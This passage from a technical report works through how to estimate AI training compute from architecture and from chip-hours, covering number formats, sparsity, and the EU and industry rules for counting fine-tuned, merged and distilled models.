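Beam's pre-training recovered from 103 interruptions in 21.9 days. Reflection reports the run's goodput, which is the time spent on steps kept in the final model divided by the length of the run. Goodput was 77% overall and 92% in the last 3.4 days, after engineers had fixed several problems. After a typical restart, the first new step came 9.7 minutes later, and the cluster needed another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of full speed. Reflection counts this slow recovery in MFU, not goodput, which is why Beam's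 MFU is 21% at full speed and 18% on average. A developer who counted it in goodput would report a higher MFU for the same run. Either method works for estimating compute if the slow recovery is counted exactly once.

### Llama 3.1 405B from its GPU-hours

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model. The card's more prominent figure of 39.3 million covers all three sizes of the model. According to NVIDIA, the H100's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s, so the chips could have done at most:

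30.84 million × 3,600 s × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The architecture-based estimate was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the short formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ with attention. Matching these requires a U of 35% and 37%, respectively. Meta's reported MFU of 41% on 16,384 GPUs, multiplied by 90% useful time, also gives 37%. The match is good, although Meta says only that useful time was "higher than 90%" and does not break down the GPU-hours. Someone who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed a U of 30% to 50% would have estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close enough for most purposes.

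The 54 days in Meta's report are the period over which Meta counted interruptions, not the length of the training run. At 16,384 GPUs, 30.84 million GPU-hours would take about 78 days, so a compute estimate based on 54 days would be too low.

The smaller models on the same model card fit the usual range less well. Meta trained all three on about 15 trillion tokens. The 70-billion-parameter model took 7.0 million GPU-hours, which implies a U of about 25% by the short formula. The 8-billion-parameter model took 1.46 million, which implies about 14%. Counting attention operations would raise these figures slightly. Applying the largest model's 35% to the smallest would overstate its compute by a factor of about 2.5, even though the same company trained both on the same chips and data.

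### Beam by both methods

Beam's 6,144 GPUs could have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 21.9 days. Multiplying by an 18% MFU and 77% goodput gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 9% above the architecture-based estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴. The gap may come from the goodput figure, because the cluster did other work for 1.7 of the 21.9 days and Reflection does not make clear whether the 77% refers to the whole period or to the remaining 20.2 days. If it refers to the remaining 20.2 days, the two estimates agree almost exactly.

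An outsider who assumed the usual 30% to 50% utilization would estimate between 7.8 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Beam, or 2.3 to 3.9 times the architecture-based figure. The top of that range is above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Epoch AI gives its highest confidence rating, which allows for errors of up to a factor of three, to estimates that assume only the utilization. The 50% estimate for Beam would fall outside that margin.

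### How well the two methods agree

Epoch AI's guide compared the two methods on a few models in 2022 and found that their estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues report a larger comparison using Epoch AI's data, covering 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both methods. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and a line fitted through the points had an R² of 0.897.

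The R² is weak evidence that the methods agree closely if these models span many orders of magnitude, as the models in Epoch AI's database do, because the fit would be close even if every estimate were off by a factor of two. The standard deviation is more informative. Erben and colleagues write elsewhere that the methods differ by a factor of two at most. But if each gap is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, an average of 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.68 is possible only if the gap for at least one model exceeds two.

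Some of the agreement between the two methods may also be automatic, because MFU is calculated from the architecture-based count. Multiplying MFU by chips, seconds and peak FLOP/s cancels the chips and the peak, leaving the number of tokens times the FLOP per token, which is the same calculation as the first method. When a developer supplies a measured MFU, comparing the two estimates can reveal a wrong number of chips, hours or tokens, but not a mistake in the count of operations per token. The methods are independent only if U comes from somewhere else, such as similar models or counters in the chips.

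### Averaging the two

Erben and colleagues propose that the EU require developers to report both estimates, and that the geometric mean (the square root of their product) determine whether a model has crossed the legal threshold. With estimates of 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the geometric mean is 2 × 10²⁵, a factor of two from each. The ordinary average, 2.5 × 10²⁵, is proportionally closer to the higher estimate. When the estimates differ by the typical factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is 1.18 times the lower one.

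An annex to the same study calls for the harmonic mean instead, which is lower than the geometric mean whenever the estimates differ. When they differ by a factor of 1.4, the two means are just over 1% apart. With estimates of 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵, however, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean is 9.5 × 10²⁴, so the model crosses the EU's threshold only under the geometric mean.

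A bigger weakness is that the geometric mean of two estimates keeps half of any error in either one, on a logarithmic scale. For Beam, the geometric mean of a hardware-based estimate at 30% utilization and the architecture-based count is 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one and a half times the better figure. Finding out why the estimates disagree would be more useful than averaging them, and the study suggests checking for errors or missing compute when the gap is large.

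Erben and colleagues lean towards the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple and a developer can use it without revealing its model's design. Epoch AI prefers counting operations, partly because it usually has to guess utilization, which a developer can look up in its own logs.

### What chip-hours include and what they hide

An estimate from chips and hours includes any technique that ran on those chips, even one the estimator doesn't know about. Choosing each move in AlphaGo Zero's simulated games took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, compared with 10¹¹ to train on that move afterwards. Counting only training passes would miss more than 99% of the arithmetic, but the chips' running time includes it. Much of this advantage depends on U, which has to cover everything the chips did. An MFU that counts only training passes would again leave out the search that chose the moves.

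If a GPU trains one model while answering queries for another, its utilization figure covers both, and Erben and colleagues note that current tools cannot divide it between them. When the two workloads use different number formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak of the smallest format for all the work, though they accept that this may overstate the total. An H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so this rule could double the figure for the 16-bit work. A developer that needs separate figures would have to run each activity on its own chips, which can slow communication between the activities.

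An estimate based on a developer's chip-hours omits computation that another company runs on its own chips. If a developer pays to use another company's model through an API to write or grade training examples, the computation happens in that company's data centre, and the developer sees a bill for tokens but no chip-hours.

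## Low-precision arithmetic and sparsity

Estimating training compute from the number of chips and hours requires the chip's peak speed in the number format used for training. Choosing the wrong format usually doubles or halves the estimate, and on NVIDIA's newest chips it can change the estimate more than eightfold.

### Number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that sets its precision. FP32, the standard 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. BF16 keeps the 8 exponent bits, so it covers the same range of sizes, but it has only 7 fraction bits. A common FP8 format has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits. The 4-bit format on recent NVIDIA chips has 2 exponent bits and 1 fraction bit, so it can represent only eight absolute values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

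The table gives the closest value to π in each format and the peak speeds of two GPUs. The H100 speeds come from Tübingen ML Cloud's specification page *H100*, and those for the newer Rubin come from NVIDIA.

| Format | Closest value to π | H100 peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Rubin peak (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 3.1415927 | 67 | 130 |
| BF16 | 3.140625 | 989 | 4,000 |
| FP8 | 3.25 | 1,979 | 17,500 |
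| 4-bit | 3 | no such mode | 35,000 |

Halving the width of the number format usually doubles a chip's peak performance because the chip moves half as many bits per number and needs smaller circuits to multiply them. The jump from FP32 to BF16 is much larger because the FP32 figures are for the chip's general-purpose circuits, while the narrower formats run on circuits built for matrix multiplication. Rubin is also an exception, with an FP8 peak 4.4 times its BF16 peak. Its 6-bit format has the same peak as FP8.

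An outsider who knows that a developer used 3,000 Rubins for 30 days and assumes 30% utilization would estimate 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in BF16, 4.1 × 10²⁵ in FP8 and 8.2 × 10²⁵ in the 4-bit format. Only the BF16 estimate is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The true totals would probably differ less, because utilization tends to fall in the narrower formats, where the chip's memory doesn't speed up as much as its arithmetic.

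Developers can train in FP8 because they use it for only part of the computation. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek used FP8 for many of its language model's matrix multiplications and passed data between components in BF16. Each group of 128 activations had its own scaling factor, which let the few available FP8 values fit the numbers in that group. The chip summed the products in 22-bit registers. In tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy compared with BF16 was below 0.25%.

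### Counting every operation equally

Most standards for training compute count an 8-bit multiplication the same as a 32-bit one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, recommends this in its *Issue Brief* because the total number of operations is the main driver of a model's capabilities. The European Commission also tells developers to ignore precision, and Epoch AI does not adjust for number format in its database.

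Erben and colleagues give some support for counting operations equally regardless of precision. They report that a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of FLOP in FP16. DeepSeek's tests suggest that the same holds down to 8 bits. Neither comparison shows how much a 4-bit operation contributes, so the case for equal counting is weaker for the newest formats.

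Counting operations equally at every precision also means that a developer's compute total can rise without a larger budget. Switching from BF16 to FP8 can yield up to twice as many operations from the same H100s in the same time, or up to 4.4 times as many from the same Rubins.

### Weighting operations by their width

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, a 2023 rule in the Federal Register, rewrote US export controls on AI chips around "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. The main threshold is 4,800, and an A100 is just above it at 312 × 16 = 4,992.

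Multiplying teraFLOPS by bit width gives an H100 a score of about 15,800 in either BF16 (989 × 16) or FP8 (1,979 × 8). Without this weighting, its rating would depend on which format the regulator chose, and a chip maker could get around the limit by making its chip slow in that format. The rule uses a chip's highest score, which for Rubin is 140,000 in both FP8 and the 4-bit format, compared with 64,000 in BF16.

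Bit-weighting makes sense for chips because export controls are meant to limit how much hardware capacity a buyer gets. It works less well as a guide to what a model can do. If DeepSeek had trained the same model on the same data in BF16, the bit-weighted count of its training compute would be up to twice as high, although DeepSeek's tests suggest the model would be hardly any better.

When operations in every number format count equally, outsiders can't tell from a FLOP total how much hardware a developer used. In the thread that backslashN started about Anthropic's 10²⁶ FLOP limit, one commenter had previously guessed that the company pre-trained its Claude Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in FP8, on about 50,000 H100s. Anthropic's statement did not specify a number format. The commenter now guesses that training used BF16 and about 25,000 H100s, after changing other assumptions as well.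 At equal utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP takes twice as many GPU-hours in BF16 as in FP8 on H100s, and 4.4 times as many on Rubin GPUs.

### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the short formula gives:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same BF16 peak. At that peak, the chips could have done 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the architecture-based estimate implies 33% utilization. Utilization is 17% against the FP8 peak, which is twice as high.

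Zhao and colleagues report an MFU of 38.9% when they count half of the attention operations and 43.7% when they count all of them. They calculated both against the BF16 peak, although they trained the model largely in FP8. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* defines MFU against the peak for the format in use. Under that definition, the 38.9% would be about 19%.

The gap between 33% and 38.9% utilization has two causes. The short formula leaves out attention, and including it raises the count from 222 billion to 250 billion FLOP per token and utilization to 37%. The cluster also processed 273 billion tokens a day, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 54 days, or 96% of the reported chip-hours. Excluding the other 4% of chip-hours raises utilization to 38.9%.

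Without DeepSeek's token count, an outsider would have to assume a utilization rate. The usual range of 30% to 50% comes mostly from runs in 16-bit formats, so applying it to peak FP8 throughput makes the estimate too high.

| Peak used for the H800 | At 30% | At 40% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| FP8 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |

This mistake appears in a comment in *artemium's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, which gives DeepSeek-V3's training compute as about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate assumes 40% of an FP8 peak of 1,400 trillion FLOP/s, which is too low a peak for DeepSeek's version of the chip. The correct FP8 peak would have raised the estimate to 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the low peak partly hid the error in the 40% assumption.

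The comment also concluded that DeepSeek got 1.4 times as much compute from each H800 as most developers training in BF16 got from an H100. But DeepSeek's own figures give 385 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip, slightly less than the roughly 405 trillion implied by Meta's 41% MFU for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in a 16-bit format. FP8 may still have helped DeepSeek, because mixture-of-experts models usually reach lower utilization than dense models like Llama 3.1.

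The European Commission's hardware formula doesn't specify which number format's peak performance to use. Its worked example for a model trained on H100s uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and assumes 50% utilization, without stating the training format. Applying the same 50% to DeepSeek-V3 with the FP8 peak would give three times the architecture-based estimate, far outside the 30% margin the Commission's guidelines allow.

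### Skipping zeros

Some chips can skip part of the arithmetic when many of the weights are zero. NVIDIA's version of this fine-grained sparsity requires two of every four neighbouring weights to be zero. For example, if four weights are 0.5, 0, −2 and 0 and the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, an ordinary chip gets the result, −5.5, with four multiply-adds, or 8 FLOP. A chip that supports the pattern stores only 0.5 and −2 with their positions, picks out the matching inputs and gets the same result with two multiply-adds, or 4 FLOP.

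Chip makers often advertise a "sparse" peak that includes the skipped operations. The H100's BF16 peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with sparsity, but the chip performs at most 989 trillion. Its FP8 peak without sparsity is also 1,979 trillion, so that figure alone doesn't identify which peak is meant. Language models usually train with dense weights, which have no such pattern of zeros, so estimates of their training compute should not use a sparse peak. Using the H100's sparse FP8 peak of 3,958 trillion for DeepSeek-V3 at 40% utilization would give 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost five times the architecture-based estimate and above the EU threshold.

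Dividing a sparse peak by two doesn't always give the dense peak. Rubin's 4-bit peak is 50,000 trillion FLOP/s with sparsity and 35,000 trillion without. NVIDIA advertises a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubins at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is a sparse 4-bit figure. The same data centre's dense BF16 peak is 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, 12.5 times lower.

For models that do have the sparsity pattern, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only operations with non-zero weights. Training a model with 100 billion weights, half of them zero, on 10 trillion tokens then takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 6 × 10²⁴. For the hardware-based method, they recommend switching to the corresponding peak performance. If this is the sparse peak, the utilization figure must exclude skipped operations, or the result will again be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

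Even 3 × 10²⁴ may be too low. The sparsity pattern lets the chip skip zero weights, but training also computes a gradient for each weight by multiplying errors by inputs, neither of which has the pattern. If the chip also computes gradients for the zero weights, the total is 4 × 10²⁴.

### One-bit networks and 0.16ND

One-bit networks restrict most weights to +1 or −1, so multiplying by a weight only keeps or flips a sign. Erben and colleagues suggest that the coefficient in 6ND could fall as low as 0.16 for BitNet, a one-bit design. They get this figure by dividing 6 by 38.3, since a 16-bit model with 30 billion parameters uses 38.3 times as much energy for multiplication and addition as a BitNet model of the same size.

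This counts an energy saving as a reduction in operations, although most of the operations remain. In the forward pass, each weight requires a sign flip and an addition, which is 2 operations, or 1 if sign flips aren't counted. Passing the error back takes another 1 or 2. Computing the weight's gradient takes 2 more, an ordinary multiplication and addition, because neither the error nor the input is one-bit. The total is 4 to 6 operations per weight per token, or 25 to 38 times the proposed figure.

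For a one-bit model with 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, 0.16ND gives 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. Counting the operations gives at least 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or at least eight times the threshold.

The energy ratio also comes from inference, but the factor of 6 it divides includes the backward pass. The saving depends on the comparison. Erben and colleagues cite reductions of 8.8 to 38.8 times, which would put the coefficient between 0.68 and 0.15 for the same arithmetic. Their annex calls for counting all operations equally regardless of precision, and the passage proposing 0.16 recommends counting the operations a model actually performs. Following that advice gives 4ND to 6ND.

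NVIDIA lists no format narrower than 4 bits for Rubin, so a one-bit network on that chip would have to run in a wider format, and a hardware-based estimate would use that format's peak performance. On a chip built for one-bit weights, the additions could use integers instead of floating-point numbers. The Frontier Model Forum counts integer operations too, but the Commission's guidelines mention only floating-point precision, so a developer could argue that integer additions don't count.

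## Which computation is charged to a model, including fine-tuned and merged models

The formulas for training compute apply to one stretch of training at a time. Most released models are trained in several stretches, and published accounting rules differ on which of them, and which of the developer's other computation, to charge to the model.

The Frontier Model Forum counts the training that went into the released model and leaves out discarded versions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting everything a developer spends on the project, except free public resources and work done only to reduce risks to society.

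Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it creates inputs that are made for this model and depend on its current state. Ordinary training meets the first condition. The games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself meet the second, because the network's state at the time shaped the moves, and the games would be much less useful for training a different program. Cleaning a dataset meets neither, since any model could use the result.

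### One project, two totals

The table applies these rules to an invented project. The "final weights" column follows Erben and colleagues, and the "whole project" column follows Casper and colleagues.

| Work | FLOP | Final weights | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10²⁴ | counted | counted |
| Post-training to improve skills | 10²⁴ | counted | counted |
| Training to refuse criminal requests | 10²³ | counted | exempt |
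| Pre-training run abandoned halfway | 3 × 10²⁴ | left out | counted |
| Small trial runs | 4 × 10²⁴ | left out | counted |
| Tests of the model's skills | 2 × 10²³ | left out | counted |
| Tests for national security risks | 10²³ | left out | exempt |
| Total | 1.64 × 10²⁵ | 9.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.62 × 10²⁵ |

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP lies between the two totals. The Forum's rules also give a total of 9.1 × 10²⁴, or 9.4 × 10²⁴ if tests count. The Forum doesn't address whether they do.

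A run can also fail in part. Suppose a developer trains to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, finds a fault, returns to a checkpoint saved at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and continues to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips have done 10²⁵ FLOP, but only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP contributed to the final weights.

The Forum leaves out discarded branches because the final model doesn't explicitly contain any information from them. Erben and colleagues compare these branches to earlier research, which every new model benefits from but nobody counts toward its total. Casper and colleagues object that a developer with a reason to report less compute could move much of its work into categories that don't count. They also describe the Forum as representing industry interests.

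The Forum represents large developers, but Erben and colleagues, who wrote for the EU, also recommend excluding discarded branches. The European Commission leaves out compute that improves a model only through lessons its engineers learned. Scaling laws also support the narrow count as a guide to capability, because they relate a model's performance to the compute that trained its own weights. A whole-project count is a better guide to the developer's resources, but it would need a higher threshold because Denain and Wu estimate that released models account for only a minority of R&D compute spending.

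Casper and colleagues exempt compute used for safety work so that compute rules don't discourage it, provided the developer can show an auditor that the work didn't also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues advise against any such exemption because it is often hard to separate safety improvements from capability improvements. In the hypothetical project, the exemption removes only about 1% of the total.

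### Several variants of one base model

Developers often release several models trained from the same base. Suppose training the base took 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a chat variant took another 10²⁴ and a coding variant another 1.5 × 10²⁴. Including the base's compute, the chat variant totals 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the coding variant 1.1 × 10²⁵, both above 10²⁵.

The Forum proposes that the developer report only the best variant from each base in a fixed period, such as six months, because assessing every variant would be very expensive and add little information. Industry's interest is easier to see here, since the developer decides for itself which variant is "best". A weaker variant with far more users might matter more to a regulator, but the developer could choose whether to report it.

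The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. It doesn't specify whether to add together the compute used to train parallel variants, so the total for the model in the example could be 1.1 × 10²⁵ or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Casper and colleagues leave variants out of their rules, but suggest that lawmakers could regulate developers or model families instead of single models.

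### Small items and the cost of records

Erben and colleagues propose letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of total training compute, unless a regulator asks about one of them. They based the 20% on measurement error, rounding up the typical 18% gap between the lower of a developer's two compute estimates and the geometric mean of the two.

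The comparison is imperfect because measurement errors can raise or lower the total, while omissions always lower it. If a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the untracked items are just under 20% of the true total, the true total is nearly 1.13 × 10²⁵. The Forum's 5% tolerance is tighter, but it covers approximations in the arithmetic, such as ignoring normalization.

The argument for a cut-off is that it reduces record-keeping. Erben and colleagues note that developers' internal estimates may be less formal than a regulator would need, so each extra item to verify makes monitoring more complex and expensive. Casper and colleagues want an itemized report that gives the purpose, calculation and compute of each activity and justifies every estimate and exemption. They concede that this adds to the regulatory burden and requires developers to send sensitive information to regulators. Their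 count is easier to keep in one respect, because a developer can add up most of a project's chip-hours without separating successful runs from failed ones.

### Training that continues from an existing model

The following examples start from an invented language model with 100 billion active parameters, which took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train.

A fine-tuned model's total compute includes both the base model's training and the fine-tuning. If the base model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning it on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, the total is 8.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training compute, though they had to guess the batch size from the one Meta used in pre-training.

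**Continued pre-training** is counted the same way but uses much more data. Training on another 5 trillion tokens, mostly code, would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Casper and colleagues would count only the new 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the base were a free, open model from another developer. They argue that such models are often poorly documented and that anyone can already use them without effort. They suggest an exception for models that the same developer released within about six months before the project began. Without this exception, a developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting from zero.

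**Partly frozen multimodal training** adds an ability, such as reading images, while some of the old weights stay fixed. Suppose the developer puts image-processing layers with 10 billion weights in front of the language model, freezes the original 100 billion and trains on 1 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 FLOP per token for each new weight and 4 for each frozen one, which adds 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP to the original 8 × 10²⁴, for a total of 8.46 × 10²⁴. The original training still counts because the frozen weights are part of the final model. If the image layers came from another model, its training counts too.

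**Quantized copies** store the finished weights in a shorter number format, such as 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Erben and colleagues don't count this conversion, so each quantized copy of the example model has the same figure as the original, 8 × 10²⁴. If the developer then trains the copy on 20 billion tokens to recover lost accuracy, that adds 1.2 × 10²².

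### Combining several models

**Checkpoint averaging** combines copies of the weights that a developer saved at different points in one run. Each checkpoint includes all the training before it, so Erben and colleagues count each stretch of training once. For checkpoints saved after 6, 7 and 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is therefore 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, rather than the sum of 2.1 × 10²⁵. The averaging takes a negligible number of operations.

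**Merging** combines the weights of models trained on different data. Suppose one copy of the example model receives 10²⁴ FLOP of extra training on code and another receives 5 × 10²³ FLOP on mathematics. Erben and colleagues count the shared base once and add both specializations, for a total of 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting the base twice would give 1.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

**Assembling experts** means using existing models as the parallel blocks of a new mixture-of-experts model. The choice of rule matters most in this case. The table shows the compute charged under each rule for ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, before any further training of the combination.

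| Rule | Ten unrelated models | Ten models sharing a base of 9 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Add the ten totals | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Add each stretch of training once | 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Take the largest total | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |

For practical reasons, Erben and colleagues recommend the largest total among the component models as the default. They argue that the assembled model mostly reuses abilities its parts already had. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way, and suggest that regulators reconsider the default if they find evidence of this. Under this rule, a model assembled from ten unrelated models of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would count as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold, although training all ten took 9 × 10²⁵.

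The default also conflicts with Erben and colleagues' rule for merging. A model made by averaging the weights of two unrelated models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but one that uses the same two models as experts counts as 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nothing suggests that averaging produces the more capable model, and Erben and colleagues say that merging brings diminishing returns.

The Commission includes the training compute of all the weights a developer merges or builds on, and the Forum counts all the compute after the developer has trained the combination further as one model. Counting each part of the training compute once fits both approaches and avoids counting a shared base model repeatedly. The total will overstate the abilities of some merged models, but when deciding which models to examine, missing a large model is a bigger problem.

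These rules apply only when the models are combined into a single model. Some products send each question to one of several separate models, or pass a chatbot's answers through a separate safety filter. The Forum and Erben and colleagues give each of those models its own compute figure, while Casper and colleagues count the compute the developer used for the whole system.

### When a modified model gets a new provider in the EU

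When one company modifies another's model, the AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible for compliance, according to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick. The European Commission considers the modifier the provider, the company with legal duties for the modified model, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

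The Commission made the limit relative to the original compute because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. If all the weights are trained, 6N cancels, and the limit becomes one third of the original number of tokens. The example model used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 13.3 trillion tokens, so its limit is about 4.4 trillion. Another company that continued the model's pre-training on 5 trillion tokens would use 37.5% of the original compute and become a provider. If the original developer did the same training, the Commission would treat the result as the same model.

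A new provider has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider takes on the heavier duties for such models.

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit falls back to one third of 10²⁵ FLOP (3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ (3.3 × 10²²) for any other model. The example model is below 10²⁵, so its fallback limit is 3.3 × 10²², 80 times lower than its true limit of 2.7 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning it on 100 billion tokens, at 6 × 10²² FLOP, would make the company a provider under the fallback, although the fine-tuning used less than 1% of the original compute. Even an estimate of the original compute that was wrong by a factor of ten would be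 enough to show that the company was under the true limit.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes cases where a modifier becomes a provider as exceptional, but at least one company has far exceeded the one-third threshold. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times the base model's compute, or nine times the threshold. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that its next model started from the same checkpoint, and the newsletter *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share of that model's compute at 85%.

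Composer 2 could also exceed the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold even if its base model, Kimi K2.5, didn't. If Cursor's share of the training compute was three quarters, the total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP when the base model used more than 2.5 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so by the short formula it would reach 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after about 13 trillion training tokens.

The one-third rule is less clear when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose a base model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one company adds 1.9 × 10²⁴ and a second then adds 2.6 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.05 × 10²⁵. The first company's addition is 32% of the base model's compute, so that company isn't a provider. The second company's addition is 33% of the compute behind the model it received, just under one third, but 43% of the base model's compute. The Commission doesn't specify which of those models counts as the original.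 If it is the one the second company received, the finished model is above the EU's threshold, but neither company that modified it is its provider.

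## Distillation and synthetic training data

A developer can train a new model, called the student, on the output of an existing model, called the teacher. The student doesn't usually contain the teacher's weights, so the rules for fine-tuned and merged models don't determine how much of the teacher's compute to count toward the student.

### Learning from probabilities or from text

In distillation, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher model gives to each possible token. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh et al., 2019) gives an example from BERT, a Google language model that fills gaps in text. For the last word of "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and small ones to many other words that would fit. Ordinary training text contains only one word at that position, so the probabilities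 carry more information per token.

The student's loss is −Σ tᵢ log sᵢ, where tᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and sᵢ is the student's. Developers often soften both sets of probabilities by dividing the models' raw scores by a number called the temperature. Raw scores of 4, 3 and 0 become probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1% at a temperature of 1, and 57%, 35% and 8% at a temperature of 2, so unlikely tokens influence training more.

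Synthetic data is training material that a model generated. The student model trains on the text alone, as it would on a web page, without the generating model's token probabilities.

### What each step costs

The short formula gives 6N FLOP per token for training and 2N FLOP per token read or written during inference, where N is the model's number of active parameters. These rates apply to the teacher, the student, and any model that grades the teacher's output.

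Distillation from probabilities requires the teacher to process every token the student trains on. With a teacher ten times the student's size, this takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. With synthetic text, the cost depends on how many tokens the developer throws away and how often it reuses the rest:

generation ÷ training on the result = (teacher size ÷ student size) × (tokens written ÷ tokens kept) ÷ (3 × passes over the data)

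Suppose a developer uses a teacher with 500 billion active parameters to train a student with 50 billion. For each of 50 million prompts, the teacher generates 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each. A free, open model with 50 billion active parameters grades the answers, and the developer keeps the best 10 for each prompt.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ |
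| Writing all 100 answers | 2 × 500 billion × 5 trillion | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Grading all 100 answers | 2 × 50 billion × 5 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Training the student on the 10 kept | 6 × 50 billion × 0.5 trillion | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| Training the student on ordinary text | 6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ |

Writing the answers takes 33 times as much compute as training on the ones the developer keeps.

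### The total under each rule

The EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should include the forward passes used to generate any synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples they later discard. The guidelines exclude the generation of publicly available synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. They also exclude the compute used to train the teacher model.

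| Rule | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| European Commission, data kept private | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| European Commission, data published | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Casper and colleagues, developer's own teacher | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Casper and colleagues, free open teacher | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

The student crosses the EU threshold only if the compute used to write the discarded answers is counted. If the Commission counted only the 10 kept answers, the total would be 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. The guidelines don't mention grading, but their general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. With the discarded answers counted, the student would exceed the threshold even if grading were left out.

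The Commission excludes compute used for failed synthetic data generation experiments whose results the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 answers and uses only the ten good ones, the compute for all 100 counts, but none of it counts if the developer abandons the dataset.

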